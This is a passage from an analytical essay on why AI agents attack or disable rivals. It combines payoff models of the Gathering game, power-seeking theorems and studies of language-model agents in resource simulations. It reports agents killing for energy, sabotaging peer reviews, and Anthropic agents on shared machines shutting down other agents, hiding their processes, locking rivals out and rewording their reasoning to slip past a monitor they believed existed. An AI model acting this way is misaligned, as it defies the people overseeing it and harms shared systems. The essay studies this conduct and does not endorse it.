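| Both agents collect twice as fast (m = 1.6) | 0.16 to 2.25 | 4.0 |
| Attacker aims better (p = 0.9) | 0.13 to 1.13 | 5.0 |
| Attack takes half as long (k = 2.5) | 0.13 to 1.20 | 5.0 |
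| Attacker always evades return fire (q = 0) | 0.13 to 1.20 | 5.0 |
| Rival dodges better (p = 0.5) | 0.40 to 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Rival dodges better still (p = 0.4) | None | 0.0 |
| Attacker discounts the future slightly (γ = 0.99) | 0.20 to 1.05 | 3.0 |
| Attacker discounts the future more (γ = 0.95) | 0.61 to 0.84 | 0.3 |

Better aim, faster attacks and skill at evading return fire each widen the range only a little. However good these skills become, they cannot raise the upper threshold above 1.6, where both agents collect as fast as they can, and only faster collecting can raise that limit.

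The planning horizon matters more. With a discount factor of 0.95, the range of densities at which attacking produces a net gain shrinks by about three quarters. With a discount factor below about 0.94, attacking produces no net gain at any density. This agrees with the finding that agents in the Gathering game were more aggressive when they discounted future rewards less.

Attacking is less worthwhile when the rival dodges well, so two agents that improve together may have less reason to fight. If both collect twice as fast but also dodge so well that p falls to 0.5, attacking is worthwhile when the supply is between 0.40 and 1.90 apples per step. Compared with the base example, these agents should no longer attack when apples are very scarce, but should now attack when apples are fairly plentiful. Measuring aggression at only one apple density could therefore show that greater capability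 raises it, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

It also matters whether only one agent improves. Suppose one agent collects twice as fast as the other and they share apples in proportion to their speed. At 0.8 apples per step, the faster agent gains only about 0.3 apples by attacking, while the slower one gains about 7.7. The faster agent gains little by disabling a rival that takes only a third of the apples, and it misses more apples while it attacks. On this measure of capability, the weaker agent has more reason to attack, unless it also aims less accurately.

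Bargaining could replace some attacks. At 0.8 apples per step, an attack gains the attacker 4 apples and loses the rival 5, assuming the rival collects everything while the attacker is aiming or out of the game. Both would do better if the rival handed over between 4 and 5 apples in return for not being attacked. At 1.0 apples per step, the range of possible deals is much wider, because the attacker gains only about 1.3 apples and the rival loses about 7.8. Agents would need a way to transfer apples and a reason to keep their promises, and Gathering provides neither. A skilled bargainer might also threaten the same rival repeatedly, so fewer attacks might not leave the weaker agent better off.

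### Do most goals favour taking resources?

Gathering agents pursue apples because their designers reward them for it. A more general argument is that capable agents will tend to acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described this tendency as one of several basic drives of AI systems. He wrote in *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that if others have resources, such systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

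That list includes both peaceful and violent methods, so the argument does not yet predict which an agent will choose. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the choice explicitly. The model's universe has separate regions, and an agent can take resources from one region to use in another. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in a region, can take resources from it without a lasting loss, and could use them to achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. The paper proves that every optimal plan then involves taking resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

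In their example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for one unit of energy, and use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it wants 1s in every region but one, and is indifferent to that region and anyone who might live there, it will burn all or all but one of the region's bits, as long as there are enough 0s to change elsewhere.

The model predicts that an agent will trade with others only while trade brings in more than force would. The net-gain formula gives a rough estimate of how much trade is enough. Suppose trading with its rival brings an agent b extra apples per step, and trade stops during an attack and while either agent is out of the game. At 0.8 apples per step, peace is then better if b is above about 0.15, a little over a third of what the agent collects for itself. If the rival refused to trade after an attack, a smaller b would be enough. But if the agent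 learned to make what it had been trading for, b would fall to zero and attacking would again be better than peace.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where the others live. Those results are hard to predict when a rival learns to dodge or prepares to retaliate. The theorems show what an agent would do if it already knew how an attack would turn out, but little about how it would find out.

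### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible reward functions. Suppose each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent with one possible outcome can expect 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3, so the second agent has more power even though nobody has specified its goal.

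*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. "Most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. For avoiding shutdown in a small example, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result from at least half of the shuffled versions to at least three quarters.

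These theorems bear more directly on self-protection than on attack. A permanently disabled agent has no options left, so most reward functions would favour avoiding that state, and shooting first might sometimes be the best way to avoid it. This argument is weaker in Gathering, because disabled agents return. The theorems do not show that an agent should remove a harmless rival. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

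*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems do not support this conjecture. Thorstad mainly disputes the much stronger claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, but some of the objections also apply to smaller conflicts. One is that an agent can find something useful without being willing to take it regardless of the harm to others. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but many would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Another objection draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering others might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

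Thorstad also questions the method of counting reward functions. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that an agent could enter but never leave, the same theorem would imply that most reward functions favour entering the network. Either designers could avoid the danger by adding such a network, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

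The bank example says little about a Gathering agent, whose reward does not include its rival's welfare. Gallow's point is stronger when agents can trade or cooperate. The general argument is probably most useful when nobody knows what an agent wants. When its reward is known, we can estimate the net gain from attack directly, and that gain may be negative even for an agent that always wants more.

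### Producing instead of taking

Omohundro also predicts that AI systems will look for new ways to use existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy. A more capable agent might therefore produce more and have less need to take from others, but there is also more to steal from a productive rival.

*Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) models this trade-off as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both start with the same number of units and choose how many to spend on conflict, losing whatever they spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, each keeps its own remaining units.

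In one example, each side starts with 4 units. An attacker that spends 1 against an undefended rival ends up with 7, a gain of 3 over peace. Now suppose each side can also spend 3 units to produce 5. Two peaceful producers end up with 6 each, while the attacker that spends 1 ends up with 11. The gain from a successful attack rises from 3 to 5 because the rival has more to take. But an attacker that spends 2 has too few units left to produce, so it ends up with only 8.

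In the full model, the effect depends on how many resources production takes. When production takes few, attackers put less into attack, although defenders put more into protecting what they produce. When production takes many, defenders do not have enough for both production and a strong defence. Attacks then become more frequent and forceful, and can exceed the level seen when there is no production.

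Reddmann and colleagues also ran an experiment in which pairs of people played 60 rounds in fixed roles. Each player had 20 units per round. In 62 pairs, they could spend these only on conflict, while in the other 59 they could also produce 30 units by spending enough. The amount needed varied randomly between 9 and 17, and players did not know it in advance.

| Average per round | Without production | With production |
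|---|---|---|
| Attacker's spending on conflict | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Share of rounds with an attack | 69% | 61% |
| Attacker's earnings | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Defender's earnings | 7.5 | 14.5 |

Production clearly reduced spending on conflict, but the fall in how often players attacked was not statistically significant. Both sides earned more, and the gap between their earnings nearly doubled. Defenders found it harder to produce because they had to keep responding to their attackers. The experiment did not compare cheap with expensive production, so it did not test the model's prediction that expensive production can increase conflict.

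The net-gain formula can include the same two effects. Suppose each agent also produces w apples per step, except while it is attacking or out of the game. An attacker then gives up another 7.5w apples, so at 0.8 apples per step, production of about 0.53 per step is enough to make attack unprofitable. But if the rival stores its output and a successful attacker takes all of it, better production makes attack more worthwhile when the store holds more than about nine steps of output. In Gathering, an apple vanishes when an agent collects it, so agents have no stores to take.

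### Stronger and weaker language models

Two studies from 2026 compare language models of different capability, one on deception and other misconduct in emails and the other on cooperation in games. Neither measures whether models disable competitors, so they are only indirect evidence.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from a simulated market. Models, usually four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions were to operate profitably, and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices.

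A ranking of 12 of the models by how much profit each made when running a business without competitors had almost no correlation with their share of misaligned emails (−0.07), and stronger models did not single out weaker ones for such emails. Circumstances mattered more than capability. The odds of a misaligned email were about 1.6 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and they rose by a similar amount when the recipient had recently sent the sender a misaligned email.

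With only 12 models, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The measure also combines different kinds of conduct. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and the main analysis found no explicit intent to deceive in the available reasoning behind any of these. More capable models might make fewer honest mistakes but deceive on purpose more often, which could leave the total unchanged. About another 21% involved collusion, which is almost the opposite of disabling a rival, because the model tries to reach an agreement with the rival at the customers' expense.

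The strongest models did not seem to benefit from their advantage. The 12 models made $3,076 on average when operating alone and $1,447 in competition, and the leading models had the largest declines. Price competition could explain these declines without any misconduct.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The models were about as good as each other at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. In a group of games that included Chicken, a close relative of the Hawk-Dove game, 20 of the models seldom took risks.

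Cooperation fell across successive releases of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. If cooperation depended mainly on general capability, it should have moved in the same direction for both companies. OpenAI's drop may partly reflect model size, since Nano models are smaller than Mini ones, but cooperation still fell from 50.3% to 6.3% among the Mini models alone.

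Within a generation, larger models tended to cooperate more. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini or Nano, and Anthropic's larger Claude models cooperated more than its small ones. But Affonso tested most of the small models against each other as well as against fixed strategies. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination. Some of the difference between large and small models may therefore come from their opponents.

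Average cooperation rates also don't show how models behave when retaliation is no longer possible. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. If the same difference appeared in environments where models could disable each other, one model might leave its rivals alone only while they could retaliate.

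## Do language-model agents respond to scarcity in the same way?

A language model usually enters a simulation with its training finished, unlike the agents in Gathering. It reads a description of its situation and replies with an action, and its weights stay fixed during the simulation. It can adapt only through text, such as notes about earlier steps. In *OpenSocialJax*, for example, the model rewrites its notes after each trial as a list of lessons and plans. Because its habits come from earlier training, it doesn't need to discover attacking by chance, but it may also keep attacking when attacking doesn't benefit it.

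### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight language models in a 30-by-30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and died when its energy ran out. It could see the 5-by-5 area around it and send messages to agents slightly further away. It could also give energy to others, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack. The prompt included the rule that an attack would kill another agent and transfer its energy to the attacker, but it included no goal, not even survival.

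In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each on a grid with no energy sources. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with their default prompt and again with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added.

| Model | Attacked, default prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, default prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
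| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper does not give the number of trials, but its averages and standard deviations are consistent with six per model and prompt. That would make GPT-4o's fall from 83.3% to 16.7% a change from five trials in six to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time, and GPT-4o's change was the most striking among the eight models tested. Across all eight, trials with attacks fell from 11 to 4 out of 48, while trials with sharing rose from 6 to 11. The sentence probably did make the agents less aggressive, but six trials per model are too few to say by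 how much.

Masumori and Ikegami's abstract attributes attack rates of over 80% to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o exceeded 80%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they also list among the larger models, never attacked in apparently 12 trials each. A model with a true attack rate of one in three would have less than a 1% chance of never attacking in 12 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials, but so did the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash under the default prompt. Attack rates differed by developer and model, with no clear trend by capability.

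Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as signs of a survival instinct. Some of the agents' statements fit this, such as "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In their other experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure beyond a lethal poison zone, and the results make a single instinct less likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often killed to get energy, went for the treasure in every trial. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave its energy away, did so in only a third of them. A general drive to stay alive should have made the same models both attack and avoid the poison, but only GPT-4o clearly did both.

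The agents also do not behave as if they were accurately calculating how to survive longest. An agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps on 20 units. Killing its neighbour at the start would roughly double that, and the prompt did not list any energy loss for attacking. Agents that cared only about lasting longer should nearly all have attacked at once, unless they expected a companion to help them find food. They attacked in fewer than a quarter of the default trials.

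The experiment is also a poor test of resource defence. The grid had no food to defend, and the attacker gained the energy its victim carried, which makes the attack closer to predation. If food were abundant, an attacker would gain more from each kill because its victims would carry more energy, although it would also need that energy less. One agent in a richer version of the same world had 343 units of energy, 17 times as much as the agents in the two-agent trial.

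The two-agent trial used only one level of food, so it can't show whether scarcity made attack more likely. The eight models tested all date from May 2025 or earlier, and no published study appears to have repeated the trial with newer ones.

### Changing the amount of food

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) came closer to varying scarcity. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared a 9-by-9 grid with eight places where food grew back. The supply stayed the same while the amount each agent had to eat per turn rose from 2 units to 7. An attack damaged another agent on the same square and used up one token, a second resource in the game. The rules list no transfer of the victim's food, so an attacker would benefit mainly from having more food left to gather. This makes the experiment a better match for instrumental aggression than the Sugarscape-style trial.

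| Food needed per turn | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 76 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 20 |

Hungrier agents made fewer attacks, but they also died sooner and so had fewer turns in which to attack. Attacks made up about 9% of 201 actions at the highest requirement and roughly 12% or 13% of about 650 at the lowest. The rate per action therefore fell much less than the count, and even this small decline is uncertain because most levels had only a single run.

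Pasichnyk also ran one game in which agents could reproduce and send messages. No agent attacked, although each needed only 2 units of food per turn, the level that had produced the most attacks before. The grid was smaller and the game shorter, so the new options may not fully explain the absence of attacks. Still, a model of attack that includes only food and fighting would give no reason to expect it.

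*TerraLingua* (2026) studied longer-lived populations. It started with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had offspring and left written notes for others to find. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps, but some populations lasted for thousands. Agents could steal energy from their neighbours, and the default prompt told them they were free to cooperate, compete or fight. A second language model labelled what each agent had done.

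Aggression was rare in every condition. Individual agents were most aggressive when they could not read one another's notes, averaging 0.12 aggression labels per agent. The condition with abundant food came second, at 0.093, and had the most aggression within groups. Agents in that condition also had a longer history of past steps, but agents with the same history and scarce food were less aggressive, so memory alone does not explain the difference.

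The food there was both plentiful and evenly spread, and ecological models predict less fighting over food under either condition. One possible explanation is that well-fed neighbours had more energy for others to steal. Agents with abundant food also interacted more often outside their own groups, which would have given them more opportunities for conflict. The first explanation would not apply to Gathering, where agents have no stores to steal from.

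Agents used the notes to record food locations, propose rules for sharing and mark territory. When they could no longer read the notes, they stole much more. The models of food defence have no direct counterpart to this effect. The notes may have helped agents avoid conflicts, as ownership conventions do for animals, but they also helped agents find food.

Differences between models can be larger than any of these effects. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) counted up to 36 rule violations per run for some models and almost none for others, even with abundant resources. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns with the same roles and rules. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. According to IFLScience, the agents run by Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes over 15 days and those run by Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 in about four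 days, or roughly 46 a day in both towns. GPT-5 Mini's agents committed two crimes, but all died within a week because they neglected their own survival.

However, each town ran only once. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the simulation with Grok agents and found that results varied widely between runs with the same setup. In one of its studies, a single agent, encouraged by its prompt, committed at least 86% of the crimes. The ranking of models in the original towns may therefore depend a good deal on chance and on one or two agents.

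### When a language model writes the policy for Gathering

Language models can also write a program that plays the game for them. Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write policies for the ten-agent version of Gathering and revise them three times. After each attempt, the model received either the average reward per agent alone or that reward plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both cases, the instruction was to maximise the reward.

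Gallego published one example of the code from each kind of feedback. The program written with reward alone divided the map into strips but also included several levels of combat. An agent would finish off a rival that had already been hit once, turn to line up a shot at one, chase wounded rivals within eight squares, and fire at others within two. The program written with the additional measures assigned each square to whichever agent could reach it first, and its agents never fired.

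The payoffs favor the peaceful program. All ten agents ran the same code, so a disabled rival's apples also counted towards the average. At best, the other nine would collect every apple it missed and the average would stay the same. The combat code is therefore harder to explain. The prompt described the beam as a way to remove rivals and called the game a social dilemma, so the model may have written what it associated with such a game. The model also saw "peace" among the measures, which may have encouraged the peaceful program even though the instructions did not make peace a goal.

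The combat barely reduced the harvest. When Gemini saw only the reward, its policies collected an average of 4.58 apples per step, compared with 4.59 when it saw all the measures. Claude's averages were 3.47 and 3.53. No policy could collect more than about 4.8. Gallego does not report how often agents fired in either condition, so the two programs show that a model may or may not choose to attack, but they don't show how often it does.

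These results provide little evidence about what a model would do if it wrote a program to compete against someone else's. The model would gain from disabling a rival, and its program could aim easily because it can read every agent's position. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat, one of its methods was to set rivals' removal timers to infinity, which would disable them for the rest of the game. But Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary experiments.

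### The same payoffs in different words

Language models often behave differently when a game's description is reworded, which can't happen with Gathering agents because they never read one. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) kept a game's payoffs fixed and rewrote the instructions. Models cooperated more when the wording was moral than when it used the language of game theory or risk. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios and found that models became more self-interested.

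Calling the Sugarscape-style trial a game appeared to make GPT-4o less aggressive. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the effect of numbers, because numbers draw attention to what an agent can win. The word "game" might instead bring to mind fair play or make death seem less serious. A researcher can't assume that describing a situation as a game will always make models more ruthless or always make them less so.

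Direct instructions have a much larger effect. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for a cooperation game under prompts that asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies always cooperated with each other, and its aggressive ones never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41% of the time, so the effect of the same instruction varied by model.

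An instruction can also lead to attacks it does not mention. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) prompted some agents to care about their own survival and reproduction, but did not tell them to attack others of their type. In one case with scarce resources, such an agent decided that another of its type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly. The victim kept trying to arrange joint hunts with a group of cooperative agents, which ignored it and later killed the attacker. The attacker had weakened a potential ally and faced the group alone.

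Changing the goal can override an agent's interest in its own survival. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up a limited budget by producing text and stop operating when it runs out. When the researchers switched the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began donating from their budgets to reactivate others, and some shut themselves down by doing so.

Training can matter as much as wording. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put two populations of 100 agents into a Sugarscape world where survival depended on trading sugar for spice. All the agents used the same base model, Qwen3-14B, and the same prompt to act as exploiters, but one population's model had first been trained on examples of cooperative reasoning from a different game. The agents with this training completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the others, and 85% of them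 avoided starvation, compared with 13%. The agents had no way to attack, so this is evidence about exploitation in trade. Still, a forecast based only on the world, the payoffs and the prompt would have predicted the same result for both populations.

### Sabotage beyond the incentive

A simulation of academic peer review allows a direct comparison between language models and a program that calculates payoffs. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated conferences of 50 agents that each wrote papers and reviewed other agents' papers. Only the best-scoring 27% of papers got in, so a reviewer could improve its own chances by scoring a competitor's paper two levels too low. This is an attack, but it does not disable the competitor. A dishonest review had a 1% chance of triggering an audit, which led to a two-round suspension.

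Two groups of five agents formed "rings", whose members could also give each other's papers the top score. Ring members run by the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, while agents outside the rings took 12% of theirs. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% and 13%.

Some of this difference makes sense because a coalition keeps more of the benefit of sabotage than a lone attacker does, as it does when removing a rival. Sabotage that keeps out one paper frees a place for another, but the saboteur cannot choose which. Suppose 40 rejected papers, each by a different author, are equally likely to take the place. A reviewer that cares only about its own paper gains an expected 1/40 of an acceptance, while one that counts all five papers in its ring gains 5/40 for the same risk of an audit.

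Li and colleagues therefore told ring members to count only their own papers, which removed the extra incentive. DeepSeek's ring members still sabotaged 39% of the time and its outsiders 12%, while the rates for Qwen were 26% and 15%. Ring membership did not increase sabotage by a program that maximised its own payoff, which sabotaged 14% of the time as a member and 17% as an outsider. The program's rates were thus fairly close to the language models' for outsiders but far too low for ring members.

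Li and colleagues attribute the excess to in-group bias. Hostility towards outsiders could explain it, but the models may also have kept trying to help their allies' papers despite the instruction. The prompt still identified them as members of an alliance and included their allies' submissions. Either way, group membership changed how much they attacked even after the reward for helping the group was removed.

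In the same study, payoffs predicted the direction of change in sabotage for DeepSeek but not for Qwen. Under one rule, every agent could submit three papers per round. Under a second rule, agents with higher past scores could submit more, so a bad review also reduced a competitor's future submissions, which made sabotage more valuable. In larger conferences of 500 payoff-maximising agents, sabotage rose from 10% of opportunities under the first rule to 61% under the second. In the language-model conferences without rings, DeepSeek's rate rose only from 12% to 20%, and Qwen's fell from 14% to 10%.

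Payoffs alone therefore don't reliably predict how often a language model will attack, and they may not even predict whether a change in the rules will make it attack more. They probably work better for a model whose response to incentives researchers have already measured under the same prompt. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game that can measure how incentives affect cooperation. Players pay into a shared pool over several rounds, and if the pool misses its target, they all lose their savings with probability p. If players care only about their average winnings, the group does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and by exactly meeting the target when p is above it. A model that contributes the same amount in both cases is not responding to the payoffs. The equivalent test for attack would vary the removal time or the supply of food while keeping the model and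 the rest of the prompt the same.

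## What have AI agents done to one another on shared computers?

Researchers decide which attacks are possible in a simulated world, but on an ordinary computer, an agent that can run commands can often stop other agents' programs, whether or not anyone intended it. Anthropic described an accident of this kind in its June 2026 system card (a report on safety tests) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

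The company had set Mythos 5 agents to work on mathematics problems. The software that launched them sometimes started several in the same directory by mistake, so they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of the agents shut down the ones they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their programs, and some left programs running in the background to keep shutting down duplicates.

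Anthropic found the incident through automated monitoring of its internal use of the model. It observed only one such case, and conflicts of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. But most of those responses presumably came from agents that had no access to a rival. Anthropic does not report how often agents attack when they share a directory, which would be a more useful figure.

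The shared limit gave the agents a possible reason to attack. If four agents split 120 requests a minute equally, each gets 30, and disabling one raises the others' share to 40 each. By the earlier calculation for equal sharing, the attack is worthwhile if it keeps the rival disabled for more than three times as long as the attack takes. An agent that can stop a program with a single command would meet that condition almost immediately.

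Anthropic does not report whether the surviving agents made more requests or solved more problems. Some of the attacks may have been mistaken attempts to clean up, because an agent that finds a second copy of its work running could take it for a leftover. Other agents thought their programs kept stopping because a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords. No such filter existed, but they changed their vocabulary to get past it.

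Anthropic called the scaffold, the software that runs the agents, "slightly broken". That fault explains how the agents came to share a directory, but not why so many responded by shutting others down. Still, these agents had to infer from indirect signs that other agents were present, whereas an agent in Gathering sees its rival on the screen.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discussed the incident again. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), the company considers the behaviour consistent with taking destructive action to achieve goals that people have set. The *Risk Report* rates the expected harm from known kinds of misalignment as low. According to a paraphrase in the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the reasoning is that the models are only trying to do a good job at the task.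 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worries that the company is too confident in assurances like this.

That assurance is of little use for predicting attacks, because the agents in Gathering were only trying to collect apples and still learned to attack. Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents rather than to this incident.

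### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how agents handle a conflict on a shared machine. Each run used three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had instructions to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), each into a different language from the others. The backend was on a fourth machine, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

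Every model got into what Anthropic calls a "turf war". The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting their own work. They repeatedly stopped one another's programs, disguised their own, and locked rivals out of the shared machine. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent settled the conflict by locking others out.
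- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Unsettled:** none of these happened.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled; dozens remained unresolved |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours; in some, force came first and a truce later |
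| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce; in some of these, force came first |

The figure for Mythos 5, about 118 of its 120 runs, measures how conflicts ended. Anthropic counted a run as a truce even if one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace, so the figure does not show how often agents disabled each other.

Using three copies of one model may also have made truces easier to reach. A truce requires every agent to agree, so if the three decided independently, each would have to agree more than 99% of the time for truces to occur in 98% of runs. But copies of one model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. This similarity can also prevent cooperation. In another Anthropic experiment, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. So even if three Mythos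 5 agents almost always reach a truce, two of them and one Opus 4.6 agent may not.

### An indivisible prize and cheap attacks

The backend could end up in only one language, and a partial migration was no use to anyone. The agents therefore could not share the prize, whereas two agents in Gathering can each collect half the apples. An agent also could not secure the prize by working faster, because a rival could later replace its finished work.

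In the earlier model of a single attack, if peaceful sharing earns nothing (s = 0), the attacker's net gain is pTa − c, the income it expects while its rival is away minus any fixed cost. The time spent attacking and the chance of being removed in return no longer matter, because the attacker has no income from sharing to lose. Without a fixed cost, any attack with some chance of success is then worthwhile. Grafen's desperado effect follows the same logic, because an animal with no territory has little to lose by fighting for one.

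Attacking a rival also took little effort and carried no risk of injury. An agent can stop a program with one command and write a script that repeats the command indefinitely. The low effort helps explain why the conflicts escalated. Stopping a rival's program is like chasing an animal off its food, because the rival can soon restart the program. Locking the rival out is closer to removing it. If a restart takes one minute and a lockout would last two hours, the lockout gains the attacker another 119 minutes for little extra effort.

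The three agents were also equally strong, because they were copies of one model. They therefore lacked the visible difference in strength that can persuade the weaker side to give way in Maynard Smith and Parker's models of conflict. Waiting was dangerous, because the first agent to lock out the others could gain a decisive advantage. One Mythos Preview agent wrote that locking out the others would be "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It considered doing so anyway, because the alternative might be an endless conflict that left the system unusable.

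The mathematics agents were also equally strong and could attack just as easily, but they could have shared at least part of what they were competing for. Four agents can each use a quarter of a request limit, although two that write to the same file may ruin each other's work. The agents therefore had something to gain from peace, and retaliation could make them worse off. The four variables give a weaker reason to expect attacks here than in the backend experiment.

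Agents with a common goal and divisible work sometimes avoid conflict by working separately. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game together. Agents run by Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by working almost entirely on their own files, while those run by older models changed the same files and then abandoned much of the conflicting work. Anthropic mentions no sabotage in either case. These agents had compatible instructions as well as divisible work, so the comparison cannot show which of the two explains the lack of reported sabotage.

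### A scramble for the job queue

Agents can also compete wastefully without trying to disable anyone. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

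This looks like scramble competition. Suppose a queue accepts jobs from each agent in proportion to the number of requests that agent sends. Two agents that each send one request a second get half the places each. If one starts sending 30 a second, it gets 97% of the places until the other does the same. Each then gets half the places again, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests.

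A scramble is harder to tell from an attack here than in Gathering, because a flood of requests can block other agents' jobs. But each request also promotes the sender's own job, whereas shutting down a rival helps the attacker only by freeing resources it can use.

The run is hard to compare with the backend experiment because Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system would have accepted without the flood, or whether the agents could have stopped one another's programs. If they could not, they may have scrambled only because they had no way to attack one another. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules might prevent this kind of failure, though it expects success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

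### How truces changed the payoffs

Agents that made peace in the backend experiment recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, not hostile intentions. In many of these runs they left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene.

An example shows why such steps might help. Suppose that each agent values a finished backend in its own language at 1 and any other result at 0, and that if they fight to the end, there is a 40% chance that no backend works. Three equally strong agents would then each have a 20% chance of success, so fighting has an expected value of 0.2 for each.

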